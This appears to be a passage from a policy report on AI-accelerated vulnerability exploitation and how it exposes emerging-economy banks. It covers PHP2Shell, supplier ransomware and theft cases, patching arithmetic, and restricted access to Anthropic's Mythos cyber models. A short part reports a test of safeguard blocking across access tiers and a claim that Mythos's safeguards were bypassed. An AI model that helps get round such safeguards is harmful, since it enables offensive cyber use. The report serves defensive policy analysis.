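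In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) criticised the site more sharply, arguing that its trend mainly reflects skewed data. He works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the site's sources. He mainly objected that CVE records do not show when a flaw first became public, which can be weeks or years before the official entry. If a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and the official entry appears on 20 March, the site counts it as a zero-day although defenders had nine days' notice. For 2024, Jericho found 320 zero-days on the site and 89 in VulnDB. Dividing VulnDB's 89 by the 620 flaws in the site's table for that year would give a zero-day share of 14 per cent instead of 48. The databases cover different flaws, so this is only a rough guide to how much the dates matter.

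Jericho also complained that the site defined its measure in two incompatible ways, by confirmed attacks and by the availability of code that could be used in an attack. The method published in May resolved this by including only flaws with confirmed attacks, but it still takes its starting date from the official database.

These problems probably don't change the direction of the trend. The flaws from 2024 had been public for well over a year by May 2026, so missing late attacks distort their figures much less, and their zero-day share was still 50% higher than that of the 2021 flaws. However, AI can't explain most of the change, because the median fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 days for those from 2021, before chatbots that could write useful code were widely available. A more serious limitation for the IMF's argument about poorer countries is that the site does not divide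 its figures by country or industry. The figures support the example's assumption that attackers have become faster, but they don't show whether EMDE banks take 120 days to patch or 30.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that powers about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them.

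AI changed that judgement. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) recounts how Calif, a security firm, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early August 2026 to work out how an attacker could seize control of a computer running PHP. A small group then spent about ten weeks on a repair that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The flaws became public a day early, when their CVE numbers appeared on forums, Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake, and another company released software that already contained the fix.

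A bank short of staff copes by ranking its patches and putting off those for flaws that seem too hard to exploit. If AI can turn a harmless bug into a dangerous one two years later, the bank has to revisit those decisions as well as keep up with new patches.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attackers first tried to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. PHP2Shell was therefore a zero-day by the strict definition, though the maintainers had had ten weeks to prepare. During those four days, even a bank that always patched promptly was exposed unless it had other protection.

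The differences began on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had taken effect. A bank with an up-to-date inventory could tell in minutes whether it ran PHP. In the earlier example, bank A would have closed the hole on 20 November and bank B on 18 February 2027.

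Many servers could not install the patch because PHP's maintainers support only recent versions. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026), based on an internet scan the day before the release, counted 4.4 million publicly reachable PHP services. Of those whose version was visible, about 79 per cent ran an unsupported one.

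Some of these operators could get a fix elsewhere, since companies that distribute Linux often repair old versions for their own customers. The others stay exposed until they move to a newer version of PHP, which can mean rewriting parts of a website that relied on the old one. Having no patch to install is a different problem from installing one late, and it may matter more for institutions that can't afford to replace old systems. Modat's figure of four servers in five is worldwide, however, and is far too high to attribute to poor countries.

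Banks came through the episode fairly well. IT Finanzmagazin's *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister* (2026) explained that banks usually keep their core systems and payment applications separate from their public websites. Germany's savings banks association saw no effect on online banking. But financial firms and the companies that supply and host their software also use PHP for customer portals and many smaller services. An attacker who gets into a portal may be able to collect customers' login details. In Japan, Shizuoka Bank announced it would temporarily take its website and banking app offline as a precaution.

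The feared wave of break-ins did not come in October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had worked, while Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The quiet month is consistent with an overreaction, but also with the alarm having worked. Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*, noted that security agencies had told organisations to update at once or disconnect their systems. Few software flaws get that much attention, and a bank that normally takes four months to patch may have done it in a day because of it.

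PHP2Shell could still provide the comparison that the IMF's claim lacks. Censys records the day its scanners first detect a fixed version on a previously vulnerable service, and sorts the results by country and network. National average patching times would mix banks with other organisations, so a fair test would have to compare only the networks of financial institutions in rich and poor countries. It would also need to allow for servers that hide their version and for old versions repaired by someone other than PHP's maintainers.

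### C-Edge and C&M Software

Two attacks on suppliers in EMDEs show what can happen when many small institutions rely on one local company, though neither is a clear example of slow patching in custom software.

C-Edge Technologies, a joint venture of Tata Consultancy Services and the State Bank of India, runs banking systems for small cooperative and regional banks. At the end of July 2024, criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks files until someone pays. The National Payments Corporation of India cut C-Edge off from its retail payment network to protect everyone else and restored the connection the next day. Reuters reported at the time that nearly 300 small banks, together accounting for about 0.5 per cent of the country's payment volume, lost access to payments.

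The security company CloudSEK traced the break-in to a badly configured server at Brontoo Technology Solutions, a partner of C-Edge. The server ran Jenkins, an open-source program that developers use worldwide, and by CloudSEK's account the attackers used a flaw for which Jenkins had released a patch in January. If so, Brontoo, a small local supplier, had gone about six months without installing the patch, 50% longer than bank B takes in the example. The banks could have lost their connection even if they had patched all their own machines.

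That makes C-Edge an example of both of the IMF's concerns and suggests that the June Note separates them too sharply. A local vendor also uses shared software. If it is as short of staff as its clients, it can be late to install other companies' patches as well as slow to write its own.

The theft through C&M Software did not involve a late patch. The company connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's payment systems, including Pix, the instant payment service. On 30 June 2025, thieves used that connection to drain accounts that C&M's clients held at the central bank. One client, BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million), according to the São Paulo police, and press estimates of the total loss were at least 800 million reais. The police arrested a C&M employee who, they said, had sold the thieves his login details for a few thousand reais.

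The thieves got in with a valid password, so even perfectly maintained software would not have stopped them. The case supports the point that EMDEs rely heavily on outside providers, but it is not evidence of slow patching.

AI played no part in either attack as CloudSEK and the police described them, and both took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. One attack exploited an old, unpatched flaw, and the other relied on a bribe. AI might make the first kind of attack cheaper, since an automated search for neglected servers would find a small supplier as readily as a large bank. It helps less where a criminal can buy a password for a small sum.

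### Is bespoke software harder for AI to attack?

The IMF's texts are inconsistent about how hard specialised financial software is to attack. The IMF in May, and Adrian and colleagues in June, counted it among the harder targets. But seven pages earlier in the June text, Adrian and colleagues had warned that AI can exploit flaws in specialised and legacy code.

The passages are compatible if they refer to different obstacles. An attacker may fail because he can't get the code, or because he has it and can't understand it. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. An AI model that reads COBOL fluently would let an attacker understand the code, but he would still have to get it. A bespoke payment program would therefore keep some protection if its vendor has never shown the code to outsiders, while an old program whose code has leaked would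 lose nearly all its protection. Adrian and colleagues don't draw this distinction, and they cite no test of AI on bespoke banking software.

Bespoke software is also protected because it is unprofitable to study, since a flaw in a program used by one bank exposes only that bank, while a flaw in an operating system exposes thousands. As with attacks on small banks in general, falling costs weaken this protection, even if AI remains worse at bespoke code than at open-source code. This is a reason to take seriously the IMF's warning in May that the buffer would erode quickly.

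Secrecy also affects how much harm a slow patch does. When a maker of shared software releases a patch, attackers learn that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, and the mass activity after the PHP release shows how fast they respond. They get no such signal when a vendor quietly sends a repair to thirty banks. A ninety-day delay may therefore be less dangerous in bespoke software than in PHP. But fewer honest researchers examine bespoke code, so a flaw may stay there until a criminal finds it.

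The two effects that the IMF describes can be put on one scale. If the vendor of a bespoke program takes six times as long to deliver a patch, the program is safer than a shared one only if attackers find and use its flaws less than a sixth as often. Suppose they do so a tenth as often. The bespoke program then has 60 per cent of the exposure of the shared one. If AI raises the rate to a third, it has twice the exposure, although AI is still three times less effective against it. (These ratios are invented.)

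Nobody has published real figures for this software. Vendors of bespoke software rarely request a CVE number for a flaw that affects only their own clients, and the Zero Day Clock excludes flaws without one. Jericho's database contains more than 100,000 flaws without a CVE number, of which attackers are known to have exploited over 800, but he admitted that it is often late to include work published in other languages, especially Chinese. The available statistics are therefore thinnest for the software most distinctive of EMDE banks.

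Most bespoke programs are built partly from shared software. A vendor that builds a loan portal for one bank in PHP writes the forms and the interest calculations, but takes the language, the database and the operating system from elsewhere. The flaws of October 2026 were in PHP itself, so they affected a portal used by one bank in the same way as a famous website. Any protection a bank gets from having unusual code is limited to the parts the vendor wrote for it.

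Adrian and colleagues recommended that authorities in EMDEs pay particular attention to the vendors behind payment and settlement systems, because risks there are often concentrated in bespoke applications that take longer to patch. They wanted vendors to write safer code and deliver patches faster, using AI tools to help find flaws. Prioritizing these vendors is sensible even if bespoke code is harder to attack, since a failure in a payment system affects far more people than a failure in one bank's loan portal.

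### What a bank can do while it waits

A bank that can't patch a system can still make the flaw harder to exploit or limit the harm from a break-in. It can restrict who can reach the vulnerable system, filter incoming traffic, separate the system from more important ones, or switch it off. Security specialists call these measures compensating controls. Adrian and colleagues listed them, along with closer monitoring of transactions, among the remedies for slow patching in EMDEs.

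Controls other than patching can greatly reduce a bank's exposure. Suppose attackers start to exploit a flaw on the day the patch is released. Bank A installs the patch after 30 days and does nothing else. Bank B takes 120 days to install it, but on day 10 sets up a filter that stops 80 per cent of attempts. Bank B's risk is equivalent to 10 days of full exposure plus a fifth of the other 110, or 32 days, only slightly more than bank A's 30. A control that works before a patch exists is even more useful, because it also reduces exposure while there is no patch to install.

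The 80 per cent figure is a generous assumption. A bank has to know how the flaw works to design a good filter, and for bespoke software only the vendor may know that. Attackers also adapt, so a filter that stops most attempts in the first week may stop fewer in the tenth. Separating systems from one another gives longer-lasting protection, but a bank has to do it in advance and may need to rebuild its network. Many of the banks that patch late because they are short of staff would struggle to do any of this well for the same reason.

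Transaction monitoring is the control that fits the C&M theft because it checks the transfers themselves, regardless of how the thieves got in. A rule that holds an unusually large transfer until a second person approves it works equally well against a stolen password, an unpatched server and an AI agent. It also needs less technical skill than most other controls. However, it delays honest customers' transfers, which is hard to accept in a payment system whose selling point is that money arrives in seconds.

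Switching a system off requires the least expertise. While Shizuoka Bank's app was off, customers could still use branches, cash machines and cards. Where most people pay by phone and the nearest branch is a day's journey away, shutting down the app as a precaution causes some of the harm the bank is trying to prevent.

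## Unequal access to defensive AI

A bank needs fewer filters and shutdowns if a friendly researcher finds a flaw before an attacker does. AI models can now do much of that searching, and Adrian and colleagues wrote that EMDEs may be more exposed partly because they have poorer access to the newest models. In 2026 the argument was mostly about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, and its successors. At first, few banks in rich countries could use Mythos Preview either.

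### From suspected flaw to installed patch

A defender with access to the model gives it a program's source code and tells it to look for weaknesses. The model lists suspected flaws and estimates how serious each one is. People then have to reproduce each flaw to confirm it is real, decide which to fix first, write the fixes, and check that they don't break anything else.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published its progress on 22 May 2026:

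| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rates a suspected flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers have checked it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers also agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic has reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking because the maintainers preferred this. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

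The security expert Bruce Schneier found these numbers suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. Anthropic explained that maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, and that they fix some flaws without announcing it.

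By October the totals were far larger. Anthropic said its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can check very few of these. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck listed 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or its partners and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That is below the usual rate of about 1.5 per cent, but even that rate would mean only four or five exploited flaws, and many of the flaws on the list are recent.

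A count of flaws found also doesn't show how much safer anyone is. If a company like JPMorganChase finds and repairs a flaw in its own trading system, no other bank benefits, whereas a fix to a shared product helps other banks once its maker has published the patch and they have installed it.

### Which kind of access an EMDE bank lacks

An EMDE bank can use a strong AI model itself, learn what others have found with one, or install the patches that result from their work. How much it loses from a lack of access depends on the software it uses.

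For operating systems, browsers and other shared products, an EMDE bank mainly needs the patches, which it already gets. Running the model would help it little, since it can't change the code of a product like Windows. It does need staff to install the patches, and other companies' access to AI gives those staff more work. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Suppose a bank can install 20 patches a month and the number it needs rises from 20 to 60. Its backlog then grows by 40 a month, and each published patch shows attackers where the old flaw was. For a while, the bank may be less safe because other people are finding flaws faster.

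Advance notice of a flaw would let a bank put a filter in place before the patch arrives. But anyone who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it, so the people who find flaws tell as few others as they can. A small bank in a country with no relationship to Anthropic or the software's maker is unlikely to be told.

Direct access matters much more for bespoke software, because no large company will scan a loan system that thirty banks in one country use. Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A supplier like C-Edge, whose client banks handled about 0.5 per cent of India's payment volume, would struggle to meet that standard. If such a vendor lacks access to a strong model, nobody else will produce findings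 or patches for its clients. The banks often can't scan the software themselves, because the vendor holds the source code. The most serious gap for EMDE banks is therefore probably their vendors' lack of access.

### Who had access in April and May 2026

Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, started on 7 April with eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven partners. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

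Four other American banks (Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) reportedly had access too. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) relayed this from Reuters on 24 April, along with comments from several senior European bankers and regulators who said they knew of no European bank with access. British banks may have gained access soon afterwards, reportedly in April, according to McCann's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (2026). But according to Payment Expert's understanding in *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, the group with access included no institution based in Europe.

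India had no partner in April, and its companies quickly asked to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on 17 April that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns the payment app Paytm, wanted to test their systems with the model. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant payment system, was working with a small group of banks on a similar request. Anthropic refused to open the programme, and the companies also faced a legal obstacle. Tech Observer's *RBI consults global regulators over Anthropic Claude Mythos risks* explained that India requires payment companies to keep all transaction data on servers in India, but Anthropic ran Mythos on servers in the United States. A bank can have its source code scanned without sending customer data abroad, but it is harder to keep that data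 out of a realistic test of a live payment system.

Indian experts disagreed about how much the exclusion mattered. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quoted Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, calling it "a security and sovereignty concern". An anonymous industry expert told the same outlet that the real task was for software vendors to keep attacking and repairing their own products, and to release patches as fast as AI finds flaws. The government could act on that advice without Mythos, and on 26 April its Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours of release.

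At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It did so over concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Payment Expert linked European banks' exclusion to a fear in Washington of spreading such capabilities too widely overseas.

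Anthropic offered financial authorities information instead of the model. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked for briefings, and in May the company agreed to tell finance ministries and central banks about weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system. The Board's members come from the G20 economies, so China and India could expect to hear the findings, but Kenya and Bangladesh would depend on others to pass them on. Central banks can use a briefing to decide what to ask of the banks they supervise, but those banks' software would still need to be repaired.

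OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber models. Adrian and colleagues judged two of them, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, broadly similar to Mythos. According to a newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, on 14 April. The newsletter also lists a TechCrunch headline from 30 April about OpenAI limiting access to its cyber model after criticising Anthropic for doing the same. OpenAI offered Europe's banks a partial substitute, GPT-5.5, to test their systems and simulate attacks. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and the EU's member states, including its three EMDEs, promising to widen access to defensive tools.

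### The June expansion and the export ban

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were software vendors, and others supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) listed fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only EMDE among the fourteen.

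The other countries on the list are all rich, but they are also close partners of the United States, so it is unclear from the list whether Anthropic selected by wealth or by alliance. Anthropic's launch announcement had named China and Russia among the states behind cyberattacks and called for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Chinese banks, some of the largest in the world, were never likely to be invited, regardless of their wealth.

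A week later, Anthropic announced the general release of Fable 5, a model in its Mythos class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the remaining restrictions as a new source of power, because AI companies now helped decide which defenders could use the most advanced capabilities.

Within days, the US government also restricted access. On 12 June the Commerce Department banned the export of Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and included foreigners living in the United States in the ban. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the US had hardened its national security systems. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic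 had restored global access.

The ban lasted less than three weeks, but it gave every foreign bank a reason to hesitate before building its defences on an American model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) made the same point about foreign companies and governments in general. A bank can protect itself by keeping a second model ready, but this takes money and staff time that a small bank may not have. American defenders also lost access, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described their frustration.

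### India's access from June to November

Reports about India contradict one another. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that government agencies and private firms had gained access. Free Press Journal put their number in single digits and said nobody had named them. In a Hindi article for Business Standard that week, Raj (2026) described the users as security agencies and IT companies, with no banks among them.

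Financial technology firms were still waiting for Anthropic's approval on 17 June, according to *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026). A deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, said he was also waiting for details. In July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said twice that the government was still negotiating with the United States. The second time, nearly two weeks after the June ban ended, he named US export restrictions as an obstacle. Some private companies may have got access before the government did, but this doesn't explain the June reports about agencies.

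CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November. Officials quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) said it would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". CERT-In is the only EMDE institution named as a Mythos user in these reports, and it is neither a bank nor a bank supervisor. The National Payments Corporation is building an AI platform on Claude, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), but the platform may not use Mythos, since Claude is Anthropic's whole family of models, most of which anyone can buy.

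During the seven months, the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of June to assess the gaps in their defences and have their boards approve a plan, and CERT-In set up a "war room" to test code with other models. In Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan said that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) put the substitutes at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. These claims differ because a model could complete most of the tests and still miss flaws that only a better one would find. Neither report explains the basis for the figure.

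### The rules in December 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced invitation with application. Its enlarged Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards on its models for people who can prove that they do legitimate security work, and members of Project Glasswing move into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include the latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2:

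| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

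The Hacker News reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks at different access tiers. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary customers, 46 for those with Defense Access and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

A small bank in an EMDE could plausibly get Defense Access, which requires proof of identity, a paid plan and a few security controls, including phishing-resistant login from 15 December. Red Team Access requires much more: a named testing team, background checks, evidence of a mature security programme (such as a recognised certificate) and proof of the testers' skill. A bank that could meet these requirements would already be one of the better defended in its country. Other banks can hire a testing firm, which can qualify with two certified testers and some evidence of recent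 work but needs separate approval before it serves clients.

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An EMDE central bank that wanted to use this tier to test attacks on its own payment system would have to explain its plans to a foreign state. Some might refuse on principle. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier.

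Because of India's rules on payment data, an Indian payment company may still have to choose between keeping its data in the country and using the strongest model. In early October Anthropic made Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 available through Amazon Bedrock with requests processed inside India, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The new tiers cover none of these models. Bedrock customers can join the programme only with an additional security arrangement that Anthropic has not yet made generally available.

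Banks can get similar capabilities in other ways. Since August, Anthropic has let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) publicised the offer in Thailand. A bank that buys one of these products doesn't need its own AI specialists. A bank can also download one of the cheap models that British officials saw attackers using in November. Because the model runs on the bank's own machines, no company or foreign government can switch it off, and customer data stays in the country.

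### The case for and against restricted release

Anthropic's argument for restricting access is that defenders need time. In May it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and in June it expected rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Attackers can't use flaws that software makers repair before then. EMDE banks benefit too, even if they don't know about Project Glasswing, because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. Donations and credits for open-source maintainers help these banks in the same way. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in such credits.

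How much a bank gains from the delay depends on how fast it patches. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in mid-April and publishes the patch in mid-July. Bank A takes 30 days to install it and is safe by mid-August, while bank B takes 120 days and is safe by mid-November. If attackers get an equally good model on 1 December, both banks are already protected. If they get one on 1 October, only bank B is exposed, for six weeks. Bank B may be in danger even sooner, since attackers can use a weaker model to find the flaw by studying the published patch.

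Admitting more defenders would also have made a leak more likely. ThePrint cited a Bloomberg report that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems on the day it was announced. This happened with about 50 organisations in the programme, and access would have been much harder to police across several thousand banks, some with weak security.

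Critics reply that outsiders depend on other people's priorities. Anthropic and the US government decided whose software to examine first, and an official openly gave America's own defences as the reason for the June ban. Selecting partners by the number of people at risk leaves a payment program in Dhaka unexamined, even if nobody intended that. Outsiders also can't judge the danger for themselves, as regulators outside the United States complained in May. Anthropic conceded part of the point in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, though it had admitted about 200 by then.

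Both sides assume that Mythos is much better than the models anyone can buy. Schneier denied that it is better at finding flaws. If he is right, Indian banks lost little by waiting, and withholding the model from attackers also achieved little. The evidence that Mythos is better is clearest for exploiting flaws. Adrian and colleagues cited a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the previous best model 15.2 per cent. As for finding flaws, Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

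The attackers of autumn 2026 used cheap tools to exploit old kinds of weakness, which a defender can find without Mythos. A bank with neglected servers can therefore do a lot to protect itself with a public model. Lack of access to Mythos matters more where the flaws are subtle and the software is valuable enough for a skilled attacker to study, as in a national payment system.

### What a bank needs besides the model

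The cost of a scan is a small part of the expense. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once the credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens of text read and $125 per million written, a token being a short piece of a word or of code. Suppose a bank's payment program has a million lines of code, or about 10 million tokens. If the model reads it all 20 times and writes 8 million tokens of notes and reports, the scan costs $6,000. Suppose it reports 300 flaws and nine in ten are real, as in Anthropic's open-source sample. At one day each to confirm, fix and test, the 270 real ones would keep a programmer busy for more than a year. (Apart from the prices and the nine in ten, these figures are invented.)

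The model can write some of the fixes, but someone still has to check them. The Hacker News cited work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. A mistake in a payment system can also send money to the wrong account without creating a security flaw. Programmers who know how the system is supposed to behave are best able to notice such a mistake, and a small vendor may have only one or two of them. If one leaves for a better-paid job abroad, access to AI will not replace what that person knew about the code.

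Getting good data is a further obstacle for banks that want AI to spot intruders as well as flaws in code. Adrian and colleagues pointed out that AI defences need good data, connections to the bank's other systems and sound governance, all of which vary between firms and countries. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Another bank would need records of its customers' normal activity, a way to give the model details of a transfer before the money leaves, and someone with the authority to stop it to do the same.

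A bank that runs a downloadable model no longer depends on a foreign company for it, but must buy or rent servers with specialised chips, keep them secure, and employ someone who can run them. A national payments operator could do this once and scan code for all the banks it connects, which would cost far less than having each bank build its own system. It could also scan the source code of the small vendors that Project Glasswing passed over, if they were willing to share it.

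## How a local attack becomes a national or cross-border crisis

A national payments operator can scan code for every bank it connects, but an attacker who compromises it could also stop payments for all of them. In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF named three ways a cyber incident can spread: customers lose confidence in a bank, a vital service has no substitute, or damage passes between institutions through shared technology and mutual debts. A payment system failure can spread in all three ways.

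### From a stopped payment system to a public bill

Imagine a small EMDE with five banks, $4 billion of deposits, $800 million of foreign reserves and annual government revenue of $2 billion. Its banks pay one another by moving money between accounts at the central bank, which keeps the ledger on its own computers. One Monday, ransomware locks those computers. (All these figures are invented.)

Payments between banks stop at once. Customers of the same bank can still pay each other, but salaries and bill payments sent to other banks don't arrive. A large country may have a second payment system to fall back on, but small countries often don't. Backups can also fail, as they did at first when a software error stopped the European Central Bank's TARGET2 system for about 11 hours in 2020, according to the IMF. An attack can take longer to clear up than an accident, because the operator has to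 be sure that the intruder has gone and that nobody has altered the balances. Where most people shop with cash, they may hardly notice the outage until the cash machines are empty.

The banks then have trouble settling. Suppose customers of one bank have ordered $50 million of transfers to a second bank, whose customers have ordered $40 million in the other direction. The first bank owes $10 million. Until it pays, the second can make its customers wait or credit them anyway, which amounts to an unsecured loan to the first. A bank that runs short can't easily borrow from other banks, because the loan would have to go through the same broken system. Having few banks helps, because five banks form only ten pairs and clerks could record on paper who owes what and settle later, whereas 50 banks form 1,225 pairs. But if one of the five holds half the deposits, its missing payments are enough to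 leave the other four short.

By midweek, worried depositors are queuing for cash because transfers are down and they can't move their money to a safer bank. Suppose they withdraw a tenth of all deposits, or $400 million. They are more likely to do so if they remember an earlier freeze on accounts or doubt that the state would protect their savings. When an attack hits the whole system, depositors have less reason to prefer one bank to another and more reason to want banknotes or dollars.

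A central bank normally responds to a run by lending to banks against good collateral, and it can create as much of its own currency as it likes. But here the ransomware has locked the accounts it would credit. It would have to deliver banknotes and keep the books by hand, so the stock of notes in its vaults could limit its lending. Foreign currency is a stricter limit. If depositors change half of their $400 million into dollars at a fixed exchange rate, the reserves fall by $200 million, a quarter of the total. Letting the currency fall would preserve the reserves but make imports more expensive. Banks with foreign parents may be able to borrow from them instead.

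An outage alone may cost the state very little. It will cost more if thieves have taken money, banks have sold assets at a loss, or the government has to guarantee deposits to end the run. Suppose the largest bank loses $60 million of its $80 million in capital. Replacing the loss would take 3 per cent of annual government revenue, which a government with little debt could manage. A heavily indebted government would pay more to borrow, and its banks would take further losses if they held many of its bonds. The IMF added that an attack on the systems a government uses to manage its debt could also raise its borrowing costs. A country that can't borrow elsewhere may turn to the IMF, whose managing director, Georgieva (2026), promised advice, capacity building and "when necessary, financial support" in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*.

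Few outages would get this far, because four transitions separate the stopped payments from the public bill. If each had a 30 per cent chance of happening, the state would have to pay after fewer than one outage in 100, compared with about six in 100 if each had a 50 per cent chance. A country that is only moderately weaker at every stage could be nearly eight times as likely to end up with a public bill. These probabilities are made up too, and treating them as equal and independent is a simplification. But this compounding is probably the best way to make sense of "disproportionately exposed", because it doesn't require EMDEs to suffer more attacks.

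### What the IMF measured in 2024

For its 2024 chapter, the IMF used a commercial database, Advisen, with more than 170,000 cyber incidents reported by about 90,000 companies. The database covers 40 advanced economies and 125 EMDEs and includes accidents as well as attacks. Most losses were small, with a median of about $0.4 million and three quarters below $2.8 million.

The estimates that matter most for financial stability come from much narrower samples, as the technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), makes clear:

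| Estimate | Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss at a financial firm in a typical year | $152 million in 2021 ($21 million in 2017) | 13 countries, with India the only EMDE |
| Worst loss at a financial firm, one year in ten | $2.2 billion in 2021 ($285 million in 2017) | The same 13 countries |
| Fall in deposits at smaller banks, six quarters after an attack | About 5% | US banks, 2014–22 |
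| Banks below the liquidity requirement if 25% of wholesale deposits leave | About 20% | 88 large global banks |
| Banks below the liquidity requirement if 25% of retail deposits leave | About 60% | The same 88 banks |

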